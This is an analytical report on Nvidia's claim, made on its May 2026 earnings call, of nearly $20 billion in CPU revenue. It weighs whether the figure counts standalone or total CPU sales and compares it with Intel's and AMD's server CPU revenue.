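# Nvidia's $20 billion CPU revenue target and its claim to lead the CPU market

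## Nvidia's server CPUs and how they are sold

On 20 May 2026, Colette Kress, finance chief of the American chip company Nvidia, said on its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that it had "visibility to nearly $20 billion in total CPU revenue this year". She said this would set Nvidia up to become the world's leading supplier of CPUs (central processing units), the general-purpose processors that run operating systems and ordinary programs.

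Nvidia built its business on GPUs (graphics processing units), the highly parallel processors that do most of the arithmetic in artificial intelligence, while Intel and AMD have long dominated CPUs for data centers. Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked on the same call about "this kind of surprising CPU number". Only two months earlier, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and then its chief executive, had described CPUs sold on their own as a "multi-billion" dollar business, a much more modest claim than leading the market. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), Kress now runs the company as interim chief executive.

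### What a CPU does beside a GPU

A GPU cannot run a server by itself. The CPU starts the machine, runs the operating system, fetches data from storage and the network, and sends the GPU batches of arithmetic. This is fairly light work for the CPU when a chatbot answers a single question, because the GPU runs the model.

An AI agent, meaning a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, needs much more from the CPU. When an agent writes software, the model runs on GPUs and produces some code. A CPU then compiles the code, runs the tests and returns the error messages, which the model uses to try again. If the agent has to look something up, the browser runs on a CPU too. The CPU also runs what Huang called the harness, the program that manages the model's memory and connects it to its tools (he gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as examples). The model may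 have to wait while the CPU works, so a slow CPU can leave expensive GPUs idle.

Training creates a second kind of demand for CPUs. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt tasks repeatedly and reward the successful attempts. Each attempt at a coding task needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model's code can run without damaging anything else. Nvidia says large projects run thousands to millions of these environments at once, and that developers often give each one its own CPU core. A core is the part of a processor that executes a program, and a server CPU has dozens of them. Nvidia's rack of 256 CPUs has 22,528 cores, and the company rates it for a little over 22,500 environments, or one per core.

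This demand grows with the number of agents and sandboxes, and a customer can need more CPUs without buying more GPUs. That is Nvidia's own commercial case for selling CPUs separately, and two things weaken it. Intel's and AMD's processors can also run browsers and compilers. And Huang said on the May call that simulators can run on CPUs or GPUs, and that Nvidia was working with the chip-design software companies Cadence and Synopsys to move as many tools as possible onto GPUs. Some of the work that agents create will therefore run on GPUs instead of CPUs.

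### Grace and Vera

Nvidia has made two CPUs for data centers. It announced Grace in 2021 and has sold it mostly alongside two generations of GPU, Hopper and Blackwell. Grace's successor, Vera, accompanies the Rubin GPU. The main figures come from a comparison by ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, and from Nvidia's datasheets for Grace (2025) and Vera (June 2026).

| | Grace | Vera |
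|---|---|---|
| Cores | 72, designed by Arm | 88, designed by Nvidia |
| Threads (programs' instruction streams handled at once) | 72 | 176 |
| Memory type | LPDDR5X | LPDDR5X |
| Maximum memory | 480 GB | 1.5 TB |
| Maximum memory bandwidth | 512 GB per second | 1.2 TB per second |
| Link to the GPU | 900 GB per second | 1.8 TB per second |

Eighty-eight cores is a modest number for a current server CPU, and Huang described this as deliberate. He said cloud companies rent out processors by the core, so designers of older CPUs fit in as many cores as possible. Agents, he said, "just want the work to be done fast", which favors fewer, faster cores.

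Memory affects what a Vera costs. Vera uses LPDDR5X, a low-power type closely related to the memory in phones and laptops, while most Intel and AMD servers use DDR5. Nvidia mounts the memory on replaceable modules, so two customers can buy the same processor with very different amounts. The 256-CPU rack can hold up to 400 TB, but Nvidia recommends 200 TB, or about 0.8 TB per CPU. A price for "a Vera" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes memory, and how much.

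The link to the GPU, NVLink-C2C, sets these chips apart from an ordinary server CPU. Nvidia says Vera's version is seven times as fast as PCIe Gen 6, the latest generation of the standard connection between a processor and the devices around it. The link is also coherent, meaning that the CPU and the GPU can each work directly in the other's memory as if the two formed one pool. A model that runs out of room in the GPU's fast memory can therefore also use the CPU's. Nvidia says Vera is the only CPU with such a link to Rubin, so a customer who wants the tightly coupled system gets Nvidia's CPU with it.

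#### x86 and Arm

Grace and Vera also differ from their main rivals in instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor can execute. Intel's and AMD's server CPUs use x86, while Grace and Vera use Arm, which the British company of the same name licenses to chip designers. Nvidia used Arm's complete core design for Grace but designed its own Arm-compatible core, Olympus, for Vera.

A program compiled for x86 will not run directly on an Arm chip, so someone has to recompile and test it. This may take little work for a company that writes its own software, since the common versions of Linux and the usual compilers already support Arm, but it may be impossible for a company that depends on an old program from an outside supplier.

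The obstacle matters much less for CPUs sold inside a GPU system, because Nvidia supplies the software for the whole machine and the customer is buying it for the GPUs. It matters more for a Vera sold alone, which has to compete with an x86 server that already runs all the customer's software. Nvidia has announced that Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro will offer standalone Vera servers, and called them "the first standard CPU option beyond x86".

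#### One CPU for every two GPUs

Most large buyers of Nvidia's AI hardware order whole racks rather than individual chips. The main product is the NVL72, a rack that works as one large computer. The current version contains 36 modules that Nvidia calls superchips, each with two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

The fixed ratio makes CPUs in these systems easy to count. Nvidia's plan for a national AI data center in Japan lists 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 13,750 Vera CPUs, exactly two to one. A smaller product for scientific computing, the NVL4, keeps the ratio with four GPUs and two CPUs, and so did its predecessor, which used Blackwell GPUs and Grace. Anyone who can estimate how many GPUs Nvidia ships in such systems can halve the number and have the CPUs. (Grace Hopper, an older module, paired a single Grace with a single Hopper GPU.)

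CPU-to-GPU ratios don't account for CPUs sold without GPUs, which can be ordered in large quantities. One rack of 256 Veras contains about as many CPUs as seven NVL72 racks.

### Four uses for one chip

On the May call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked Huang whether the $20 billion covered only Veras sold alone or also those sold with Rubin. In his answer, Huang listed four ways customers use Vera.

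Nvidia offers Vera paired with Rubin GPUs. "We'll sell millions of Rubins," he said, with one Vera for every two. Nvidia also offers Vera as a standalone CPU, in servers with one or two processors and in the 256-CPU rack.

In the third, Vera runs storage systems, together with a network adapter called ConnectX-9 and Nvidia's storage software. As a language model reads, it saves intermediate results for the text it has already processed so that it does not have to compute them again. When an agent works through hundreds of thousands of words, these results can outgrow the GPU's memory. To hold them, Nvidia offers a storage rack named STX, which Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes as an extension of GPU memory onto flash drives. Nvidia (2026) sells it as the Vera BlueField-4 STX, after the CPU and the data-handling processor inside.

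The fourth use combines Vera and the same network adapter with security software. The combination keeps customers' workloads separate and supports confidential computing, which shields data even while a processor is working on it, so that the machine's owner cannot read what a customer is doing. Huang did not name a product for this use.

When counting CPU sales, it is useful to separate attached CPUs, which Nvidia sells in systems that also contain its GPUs, from standalone CPUs, which it sells without them. Huang's first use is attached and his second is standalone. He listed the storage and security versions separately, but they fit better as standalone because he described them as a Vera with an adapter and software and didn't mention a GPU. Sales of attached CPUs rise and fall with GPU sales, while standalone sales depend on customers wanting the CPU itself.

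### How Nvidia came to sell CPUs alone

Nvidia (2021) announced Grace on 12 April 2021 as a chip to work alongside GPUs on very large AI and scientific computing jobs. The first buyers were two supercomputing centers, one in Switzerland and one at Los Alamos in the United States. Nvidia stressed that Grace would not compete directly with Intel's Xeon and AMD's EPYC, the two main families of server CPU (HotHardware, *NVIDIA Grace Next-Gen Arm CPU Delivers 10x Performance Lift*, 2021), and that it would keep supporting other companies' CPUs.

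Nvidia softened this position within a year. In March 2022 it introduced the Grace CPU Superchip, a module with two Grace processors, 144 cores in total and no GPU. Server makers could combine it with up to eight Hopper GPUs or build it into "standalone CPU-only systems", according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Introduces 144-Core Grace CPU ‘Superchip’ for AI, HPC* (2022). Nvidia later added the C1, a version for servers with a single Grace processor, aimed at cloud companies, telecoms operators and storage.

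Four years later, on 26 January 2026, Huang told Bloomberg, "For the very first time, we're going to be offering Vera CPUs." He meant Vera as a separate part of a data center's equipment, and the statement was true of Vera. Jacobs (2026), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's Vera CPU will challenge Xeon and Epyc*, went further and wrote that Nvidia would for the first time sell a processor able to run a full computing stack on its own, but Nvidia had already offered Grace that way. Since then, Nvidia's ambition had grown and agents had given customers a new reason to buy.

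The first named customer was CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs. In a joint press release the same day, CoreWeave (2026) said it would adopt Nvidia's CPU platform. Nvidia also bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares that day. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) called the investment the latest of the circular financing deals that have fed worries about a bubble. Because Nvidia helps finance CoreWeave, CoreWeave's early commitment is weaker evidence of demand than one from a customer without Nvidia's financing.

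In March, Huang said at GTC, Nvidia's main conference, "We never thought we will be selling CPUs standalone." He added that the company was selling a lot of them and that this would "for sure be a multi-billion dollar business". Nvidia had already offered CPUs without GPUs in the Grace Superchip, so perhaps he meant that nobody at the company had expected the volume. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia will only produce one 88-core Vera CPU model* (2026) still concluded that Nvidia's real aim was to supply its own GPU racks and that it had no plan, for the time being, to compete with AMD and Intel across the market. Nvidia also said in March that Vera was in full production and that partners would have it in the second half of 2026. The first systems reached customers in May.

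Huang's March forecast of a few billion dollars covered only standalone CPUs, while Kress's May figure of $20 billion was for total CPU revenue, so the second is not an update of the first.

### Nvidia's financial year

Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 covers most of calendar 2026. Fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks, with the extra week in the fourth quarter, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the US securities regulator.

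| Quarter of fiscal 2027 | Dates | Weeks | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 January to 26 April 2026 | 13 | $81.6 billion |
| Second | 27 April to 26 July 2026 | 13 | $96.2 billion |
| Third | 27 July to 25 October 2026 | 13 | $115.8 billion |
| Fourth | 26 October 2026 to 31 January 2027 | 14 | $130 billion, plus or minus 3% (forecast) |

If fourth-quarter revenue matches the midpoint of the forecast, Nvidia's revenue for the year will be about $424 billion. CPU revenue of $20 billion would be large enough to challenge Intel and AMD, but it would be a little under 5% of that total.

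The extra week accounts for more than half of the $14 billion revenue increase that Nvidia forecasts for the fourth quarter, if weekly revenue stays at the third quarter's level of about $8.9 billion. It would also raise quarterly CPU revenue by nearly 8%, even if weekly CPU sales did not grow.

Production shipments of Vera Rubin systems began only in the third quarter, so the CPUs that Nvidia sold inside GPU systems during the first half of the year were essentially all Grace. Vera has 27 weeks to contribute to the CPU target through those systems. In the first 13 of them, the Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That sum is revenue from the whole platform, including GPUs, and its similarity to the CPU target is a coincidence.

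## What Nvidia said and what the $20 billion includes

Kress gave the CPU figure in her prepared remarks, in a short passage about agents and reinforcement learning. She mentioned "the success of our Grace CPU", described Vera's performance, and said that Vera opened a $200 billion market Nvidia had never addressed. She then gave the figure of nearly $20 billion in "total CPU revenue this year", but did not explain what "total" covered.

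The figure was ambiguous because it came straight after the new market for Vera, which suggested sales of Vera on its own, while "total CPU revenue" literally means everything Nvidia earns from CPUs, including the Graces and Veras inside its GPU systems. When Arya asked which it was, Huang replied, "The $20 billion is for standalone CPU." He then listed Vera's four uses and repeated the answer, but his closing words are garbled in Nvidia's transcript ("of the $20 billion is a standalone") and may be missing a word such as "all" or "most".

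Huang's answer doesn't fit the literal meaning of Kress's phrase, and nobody on the call reconciled the two.

### Standalone or total

Whether the $20 billion includes CPUs attached to GPU systems makes a difference of billions of dollars. Kress said in August that Grace had brought in more than $5 billion over the previous 12 months, and most Grace CPUs go into GPU systems. For illustration, this example assumes that attached CPUs bring in $5 billion this year. If the $20 billion is a total, Nvidia has to sell about $15 billion of standalone CPUs. If it covers only standalone CPUs, Nvidia has to sell a third more of them, and its total CPU revenue will be about $25 billion.

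Huang's version has reasonable support. He was the chief executive, an analyst had put the choice to him clearly, and his first answer was unambiguous. Kress spoke again after him, about how quickly Vera Rubin would ramp up, but did not correct him. His version also fits the description of the $200 billion market as one Nvidia had "never addressed before." Nvidia had been selling CPUs inside GPU systems for years, so the new market could only be the one for CPUs sold alone.

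The case that the $20 billion includes attached CPUs is stronger. Kress used the word "total" in her prepared text, while Huang was answering off the cuff. The two statements also conflict, because if standalone CPUs bring in nearly $20 billion and attached CPUs bring in anything, the total must be higher than Kress's figure. Huang said of the Veras inside Rubin systems that "we price those too", so he wasn't treating them as free.

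Her later statements also fit this reading. She spoke of "total server CPUs" in August, with Huang on the call, and of "total CPU revenue" again in November. Two months before the May call, Huang had described the standalone business as "multi-billion dollar", which would be an odd description of a business about to reach $20 billion.

The $20 billion therefore probably covers attached and standalone CPUs together, and Huang probably misspoke or was thinking of the new part of the business. Adding attached sales to the $20 billion would probably count them twice.

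Adding the $20 billion to Nvidia's much larger forecast for Blackwell and Rubin could also count some revenue twice. Nvidia said in May that it expected $1 trillion in revenue from the two from 2025 through calendar 2027. James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked about products left out of that sum, and Huang confirmed that it included no standalone Vera CPUs. He expected them to be the second-largest source of sales beyond the $1 trillion, after Nvidia's growing share of work for the leading AI developers. Attached CPUs come with the Blackwell and Rubin systems, so their revenue is presumably already in the $1 trillion. If the $20 billion covers both standalone and attached CPUs, only the standalone part adds to the $1 trillion.

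The total also depends more on Nvidia's accounting than a figure for standalone CPU sales would. A customer who orders an NVL72 rack pays for a whole system, and Nvidia decides how much of the price to credit to the CPUs.

#### Why it is not Vera's first-year revenue

If the $20 billion is a total, it includes revenue from Grace as well as Vera, so the many descriptions of it as Vera's first-year revenue are wrong. Essentially all the Nvidia CPUs inside GPU systems in the first half of fiscal 2027 were Graces, and Nvidia was still selling Grace Blackwell systems in the third quarter.

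Vera doesn't have a full year of sales in fiscal 2027 either. The first standalone systems reached customers in May, and Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin in August, according to Nvidia's *Q2 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The description would be nearly right under Huang's version, since most of the CPUs Nvidia now sells alone are presumably Veras. It may have come from that version.

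### What "visibility" means

Companies use "visibility" to mean future sales they can foresee. The word has no accounting definition and is easy to confuse with several firmer measures of sales.

A cloud company might, for example, tell Nvidia in May that it plans to install 10,000 Vera CPUs by the end of the year. Nvidia can include them in its visibility, even though the customer has not committed to buying any. In July the customer orders 8,000, and Nvidia delivers 5,000 of them by 31 January, when fiscal 2027 ends. Only those 5,000 count as revenue for fiscal 2027, because a company normally recognizes revenue from hardware when the customer takes control of it. The other 3,000 on order will count in fiscal 2028, and the 2,000 never ordered may not count at all.

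Kress did not say how much of the $20 billion customers had already ordered. She said on the May call that Nvidia had purchase orders for Vera Rubin and that almost all its major customers were ready, but she was talking about the whole system rather than the CPU alone. An order also doesn't guarantee revenue within the year. In August she said Nvidia would ship some customers' large purchases over several quarters.

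Formal guidance is the forecast a company publishes for a stated period, usually with a range, and investors judge its next results against it. In May, Nvidia's revenue guidance was $91 billion, plus or minus 2%, and covered only one quarter. Kress also gave full-year expectations for profit margins, operating costs and tax, but the guidance did not include a figure for CPUs. She had given the $20 billion figure earlier, while describing the business.

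Nvidia has recently been cautious in its revenue guidance. The midpoint of its second-quarter forecast was $91 billion, and revenue was $96.2 billion, about 6% higher. The midpoint for the third quarter was $108 billion, and Nvidia reported on 17 November that revenue was $115.8 billion, about 7% higher. Nvidia had not given a CPU figure before, so there is no similar record to check this one against.

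The closest comparison is the $1 trillion figure for Blackwell and Rubin, which Schneider also described as "visibility". That figure seems to have been too low. After Nvidia forecast 70% growth for fiscal 2028, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein estimated on the August call that the new outlook was about $200 billion higher. He asked how much of the increase came from higher prices and how much from products such as Vera, but Huang did not break it down. So a figure based on visibility isn't necessarily inflated, but Nvidia had years of experience forecasting sales of GPU systems and very little forecasting sales of standalone CPUs.

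Nvidia does not list CPU revenue separately in its sales figures, so even after the year ends, outsiders will know the total only if the company chooses to announce it. In May it began reporting sales in two main divisions, Data Center and Edge Computing (which includes PCs, game consoles, robots and cars). It splits Data Center sales between hyperscalers and a second group made up of smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Kress also gave first-quarter figures for data-center computing ($60 billion) and networking ($15 billion), without separating out CPUs.

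### Which year is "this year"?

Kress could have meant calendar 2026, but fiscal 2027 is much more likely. In May she described the Vera Rubin schedule in Nvidia's own quarters, from "Q3" to "Q1 of next year", and she specified "calendar 2027" when she meant the ordinary year. In August she forecast CPU revenue for fiscal 2028, and the natural comparison is with fiscal 2027. She wasn't perfectly consistent, since in August she also compared the capacity cloud companies would have when they "exit the year" with the end of 2025, but she was talking about other companies' data centers.

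The two periods share most of their days. Fiscal 2027 leaves out the first 25 days of January 2026 and takes in all 31 days of January 2027. These are very different months for Nvidia, as its total revenue shows:

- In the quarter that ended in January 2026, revenue was about $68 billion over 13 weeks, so 25 days were worth about $19 billion.
- In the quarter that ends in January 2027, Nvidia forecasts $130 billion over 14 weeks, so 31 days are worth about $41 billion.

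Total revenue is therefore about $22 billion higher in the fiscal year than in the calendar year, which is roughly 5% of the $424 billion that Nvidia is on course to earn. If CPU sales followed the same pattern, using the fiscal year would add about $1 billion toward the $20 billion target. The real difference is probably larger, because Vera was not yet on sale in January 2026 and Nvidia expects to be shipping it in volume in January 2027. The target is easier to reach in the fiscal year, which this report uses from here on.

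### The $200 billion market

The $200 billion figure in Kress's remarks is Nvidia's estimate of a total addressable market (TAM), the amount that all customers together might spend on a kind of product from any seller. It is not a forecast of Nvidia's own sales. Kress and Huang each gave the figure on the May call, but neither said which year it referred to or how Nvidia had calculated it. They also did not say how much of it was in China, although Nvidia's revenue outlook excluded data-center computing sales to China.

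The $20 billion and $200 billion figures probably cover different things, so their ratio, one tenth, is not a reliable estimate of the market share Nvidia expects in its first year. Nvidia described the $200 billion market as new to it, so that figure should exclude the CPUs it already sells inside its own GPU systems. The $20 billion probably includes them. If so, Nvidia's expected share of the new market is less than a tenth, and how much less depends on CPU sales within those systems. This also assumes that the $200 billion refers to this year.

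"Never addressed before" is also an exaggeration, because Nvidia introduced a Grace product for servers without GPUs in 2022. It is fair to say that Nvidia had never seriously tried to win this market.

### How the wording changed

Kress has discussed the subject again on both earnings calls since May. She was also interim chief executive by the second call, on 17 November, because Huang had resigned five days earlier.

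| | 20 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she described | Total CPU revenue | Demand for total server CPUs | Total CPU revenue |
| Amount | Nearly $20 billion | About $20 billion | More than double the year before |
| Period | "This year" | Not stated | Fiscal 2028 |
| Nvidia's position | "The world-leading CPU supplier" | "One of the world's leading server CPU suppliers" | None reported |

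The most important change came in August, when Nvidia described the $20 billion as demand instead of revenue. Kress said, "We continue to see demand for approximately $20 billion in total server CPUs." Nvidia can earn revenue only from the demand it can supply. Kress had made this distinction a few minutes earlier, when she said that customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's whole business doubling in the following year, but that the company expected to grow only about 70% because it could not get enough supply.

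Nvidia expected to meet about 85% of the demand it saw for fiscal 2028 (1.7 divided by 2). At the same ratio, $20 billion of CPU demand would become $17 billion of revenue. This is only a rough illustration of how much the change of word could matter, because the ratio comes from a different year and from a business made up mostly of GPUs.

The August sentence also had no date, so it would still be true if Nvidia could not make enough CPUs by January and some of the $20 billion moved into fiscal 2028.

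Her claim about Nvidia's position also became weaker. Nvidia could rank third, behind Intel and AMD, and still be "one of the world's leading" suppliers. In May she had based the claim directly on this year's $20 billion, but she later tied it to the next year's growth, saying that CPU revenue would more than double in fiscal 2028, "positioning us" among the leaders. She also added the word "server", which sensibly narrowed the claim because Intel and AMD sell huge numbers of PC processors too, and Nvidia was not expected to overtake them there soon.

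By August, Nvidia was no longer explicitly promising $20 billion of CPU revenue in fiscal 2027. People speak loosely on earnings calls, and Kress may have meant nothing by the new wording, but every difference made the statement easier to meet, which is hard to attribute to chance. Still, the changes don't show that Nvidia had lost customers or given up on the target. "Continue to see" suggests that the demand was still there, and Kress described the supply outlook as improving.

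Nvidia did not renew the promise on the November call, as far as published accounts show. Tom's Hardware quoted Kress as saying that Nvidia saw "very strong demand for Vera" and expected total CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of the call, gives the same forecast and adds that demand for CPUs far exceeded supply. Neither gives a CPU revenue figure for fiscal 2027.

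Nvidia did give a full-year figure for another business that its accounts don't report separately. According to AlphaSense, management said that physical AI, which includes robots and self-driving cars, was on track to exceed $25 billion for the year. With less than 11 weeks of the year left, the company must have had a good idea of its CPU revenue too. The lack of a similar statement about CPUs is evidence against the target, but only mild evidence, because Nvidia may have had other reasons to withhold the number, such as to avoid telling competitors how many chips it is selling.

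### The forecast for fiscal 2028

Kress had already forecast the doubling in August, when she called it a "preliminary expectation", although some reports of the November call could give the impression that it was new. Between the two calls, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the whole company from about 70% to about 75%, while the CPU forecast stayed at "more than double". That phrase has no upper limit, so Nvidia could have become more optimistic about CPUs without changing it.

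The forecast is easy to mistake for confirmation of the $20 billion. It is a ratio, and it says nothing about the number being doubled:

| CPU revenue in fiscal 2027 | What "more than double" means for fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | More than $40 billion |
| $15 billion | More than $30 billion |
| $10 billion | More than $20 billion |

In the last case, Nvidia would miss the May target by half, reach it a year late, and still meet its forecast for fiscal 2028. A CPU shortage this year would make the doubling easier, because late deliveries would move revenue from the first year to the second.

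Higher prices could also help. Kress said in August that price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, though Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia had not disclosed their size or which products they covered. If they include CPUs, CPU revenue could double without Nvidia selling twice as many.

If Nvidia's revenue grows by 75% and its revenue from attached CPUs grows at the same rate, standalone CPU sales have to more than double for total CPU revenue to double as forecast. Attached revenue might grow faster, since Vera will replace Grace in more systems and Nvidia may credit more of each system's price to Vera. Otherwise, the forecast depends on customers buying many more CPUs without GPUs.

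## What Intel and AMD earn from server CPUs

Nvidia's two main rivals, Intel and AMD, don't publish their server CPU revenue either. Both report sales by business segment, and the segment that includes server CPUs also includes other products. In 2025, Intel's Data Center and AI segment brought in $16.8 billion and AMD's Data Center segment brought in $16.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyst says Nvidia poised to capture two-thirds of the x86 server CPU* (2026). Nvidia's $20 billion target is higher than either figure, and the article concluded that it would make Nvidia the largest supplier of server CPUs.

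The segment figures in that comparison overstate CPU sales, especially AMD's, because they include GPUs and other chips. But they are also a year old, which has the opposite effect because both companies have grown very fast since.

Nvidia later clarified that the $20 billion includes attached CPUs as well as standalone ones, Tom's Hardware reported in the same article. This settles the conflict between Kress's figure and Huang's answer in favor of Kress, who had called the figure a "total."

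### CPU sales in 2025

AMD's server CPU revenue is harder to estimate than Intel's because AMD's segment combines EPYC server CPUs with other products. These include Instinct GPUs for AI, which compete with Nvidia's main business, and smaller products such as Pensando network processors. AMD does not publish a separate figure for each, so the $16.6 billion is consistent with widely different amounts of CPU revenue.

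Intel's segment revenue is closer to a CPU figure. According to heise online's *Nvidia aims to become the largest processor provider* (2026), it comes mainly from Xeon processors because Intel has largely missed the market for AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). The main exception is what Intel calls purpose-built silicon, which is its custom chip business, according to Martin's *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (2026). Those chips have mostly handled network traffic, though Intel is now also developing a security processor with Fortinet.

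Tom's Hardware put the whole x86 server CPU market at around $30 billion, which looks too high for Intel's and AMD's main server chips. The two companies' segments total $33.4 billion, so CPU sales of $30 billion would leave only $3.4 billion for all of AMD's Instinct GPU sales that year, Intel's custom chips and everything else. The article itself says Xeon and EPYC sales were each "well below $16 billion."

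Dean McCarron, president of Mercury Research, which tracks processor sales, gave the article figures that imply a lower total, between $22.5 billion and $26.5 billion. He said Intel and AMD shipped nearly 20 million data center processors in 2025, and Mercury's average prices were about $1,125 for Intel's and $1,325 for AMD's. The low end of the range assumes Intel made all 20 million, and the high end assumes AMD did. The $30 billion may include cheaper x86 server chips that McCarron left out.

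These figures also make it possible to estimate how the total divides between the companies, once there is an assumption about Intel. Suppose server CPUs made up 80% of its segment, or $13.4 billion. At $1,125 each that is 11.9 million chips, which leaves about 8.1 million for AMD, worth $10.7 billion. A higher share for Intel means fewer chips for AMD:

| Server CPUs as a share of Intel's segment (assumed) | Intel's server CPU revenue, 2025 | AMD's server CPU revenue, 2025 | Server CPUs as a share of AMD's segment |
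|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $13.4 billion | $10.7 billion | 64% |
| 95% | $16.0 billion | $7.7 billion | 46% |

The 95% comes from Tom's Hardware's ceiling of $16 billion. The 80% is a guess, chosen to leave a generous $3.4 billion for Intel's other products. Both rows leave AMD a plausible $6 billion to $9 billion for Instinct and its other products. The estimate's main weakness is that it relies on one firm's average prices. Small errors in those prices would change AMD's figure quite a lot, because the calculation assigns AMD all the chips not attributed to Intel.

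Intel was well ahead of AMD in server CPUs in 2025, although their reporting segments were almost the same size. Nvidia therefore has to pass Intel to lead the market.

### Growth in 2026

Both segments have grown in every quarter of 2026. The fourth-quarter figures in this table are estimates from the companies' guidance.

| Quarter of 2026 | Intel, Data Center and AI | AMD, Data Center |
|---|---|---|
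| First | More than $5 billion | $5.8 billion, up 57% on the year before |
| Second | $6.3 billion, up 59% | $6.7 billion, up 107% |
| Third | $7.3 billion, up 78% | $8.5 billion, up 97% |
| Fourth (estimate) | $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion | About $12.2 billion |
| Full year (estimate) | $26 billion to $27 billion | About $33 billion |

Intel's data center revenue averaged $4.2 billion a quarter in 2025 and was about a fifth higher in the first quarter of 2026. In its second-quarter release, Intel (2026) reported growth of 59%. By the third quarter, Intel (2026) was reporting its strongest data center growth in 15 years, and its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called demand for Xeon "extraordinary". The company named hyperscalers, AI clouds and ordinary businesses as buyers, and said AI agents were increasing demand for CPUs.

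Some of this growth came from products other than Xeon. Martin reported that revenue from purpose-built silicon more than doubled in the third quarter, so Xeon revenue must have grown a little more slowly than the segment's 78%. If other products made up at most a fifth of the segment a year earlier and roughly doubled, Xeon revenue still rose by more than 70%.

AMD reported growth of 57% in the first quarter (AMD, 2026) and 107% in the second (AMD, 2026). The second figure makes the quarter look better than it was, because it is measured against a quarter when US export controls had hurt sales of an Instinct GPU made for China. Part of the increase was therefore a recovery in GPU sales, which is little evidence of how EPYC performed.

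The third quarter is more useful, because Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, spoke about servers separately. According to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026), she said that server sales to cloud companies and to enterprises had both more than doubled. AMD had earlier forecast growth of more than 80%. The whole segment grew 97%, so server CPUs grew slightly faster than the segment's GPUs and other products, and their share of the segment was no lower than a year before.

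Su also gave agents much of the credit. Cloud companies added EPYC servers to run them, and OpenAI chose EPYC as the host CPU for its first custom AI accelerators, the same job that Grace and Vera do beside Nvidia's GPUs. AMD began selling Venice, its next generation of EPYC, in the third quarter. It has also designed an all-CPU rack, Helion, with up to 144 Venice processors and nearly 74,000 threads, compared with about 45,000 threads in Nvidia's rack of 256 Veras. The demand from agents that led Nvidia to sell CPUs on their own has also been increasing its rivals' sales.

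#### The fourth quarter

Intel's fourth-quarter forecast disappointed investors, and its shares fell sharply. It expects total revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, down from $16.5 billion. The weakness is in PCs rather than servers. Martin (2026) reports in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* that Intel expects client sales, which are mostly PC processors, to fall 20% from the third quarter.

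A 20% fall would cut the client business's revenue from $8.1 billion to about $6.5 billion. Intel's remaining sales to outside customers, including those of its contract chip manufacturing business, were about $1.1 billion in the third quarter. If those sales stay level, the data center segment would have to bring in the remaining $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion of Intel's forecast revenue. The forecast therefore implies that the segment will grow again, by about 8% at the midpoint.

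Two estimates put AMD's fourth-quarter data center revenue at about $12.2 billion. The first starts from the company's forecast of about $17 billion in total revenue, plus or minus 3%. AMD's other businesses brought in $4.8 billion in the third quarter, and if that doesn't change, $12.2 billion is left for the data center. The second uses Su's remark, reported in Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%* (2026), that the segment's full-year revenue would more than double. Twice the 2025 figure is $33.3 billion, and AMD had earned $21.0 billion by the end of September, which leaves a little over $12.2 billion.

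GPUs would probably account for most of the rise from $8.5 billion to $12.2 billion in one quarter. AMD has started shipping Helios, which competes with Nvidia's NVL72 rack, and Su expected deployments to increase substantially in the fourth quarter. Applying the CPU share from earlier quarters to this one would therefore be a mistake.

Su also said she expected AMD's server revenue to double in 2027, so Kress's forecast that Nvidia's CPU revenue will more than double in fiscal 2028 sounds less remarkable. If both are right and Nvidia's CPU revenue only slightly more than doubles, Nvidia will barely gain on AMD.

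### Shortages and prices

Intel would have sold more server CPUs in the third quarter if it had been able to make them. Tan said he was "disappointed" not to have met demand, and gave three reasons:

- Intel 3, the manufacturing process behind many of its current Xeons, still yields too few working chips and takes too long to complete them, though both are improving.
- The whole industry is short of advanced substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of the machine. Intel needs them for the packaging in its latest Xeons.
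- An explosion in October at its factory in Kiryat Gat, Israel, killed two workers and shut the plant. Tan said this would reduce fourth-quarter shipments of server CPUs made on an older process.

The explosion happened on 14 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *INTC Stock Tumbles After-Hours After Q3 PC Slump* (2026). Intel gave its fourth-quarter forecast 15 days later, so that forecast should already allow for the damage.

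To fix the shortage, Intel has announced a €5 billion expansion of Xeon production and raised $23 billion by selling shares. But new production equipment takes a long time to install and bring to full production, so this money is likely to yield few extra chips by the end of January.

The shortage doesn't affect all customers equally. An executive at a company that builds Intel-based systems told Martin he hadn't seen a shortage. He suspected server makers such as Dell had secured enough chips for ordinary businesses, while hyperscalers would buy every chip Intel had. Hyperscalers are the customers most able to run their software on Arm. If Intel can't supply them, some that would otherwise have stayed with Xeon may buy Vera.

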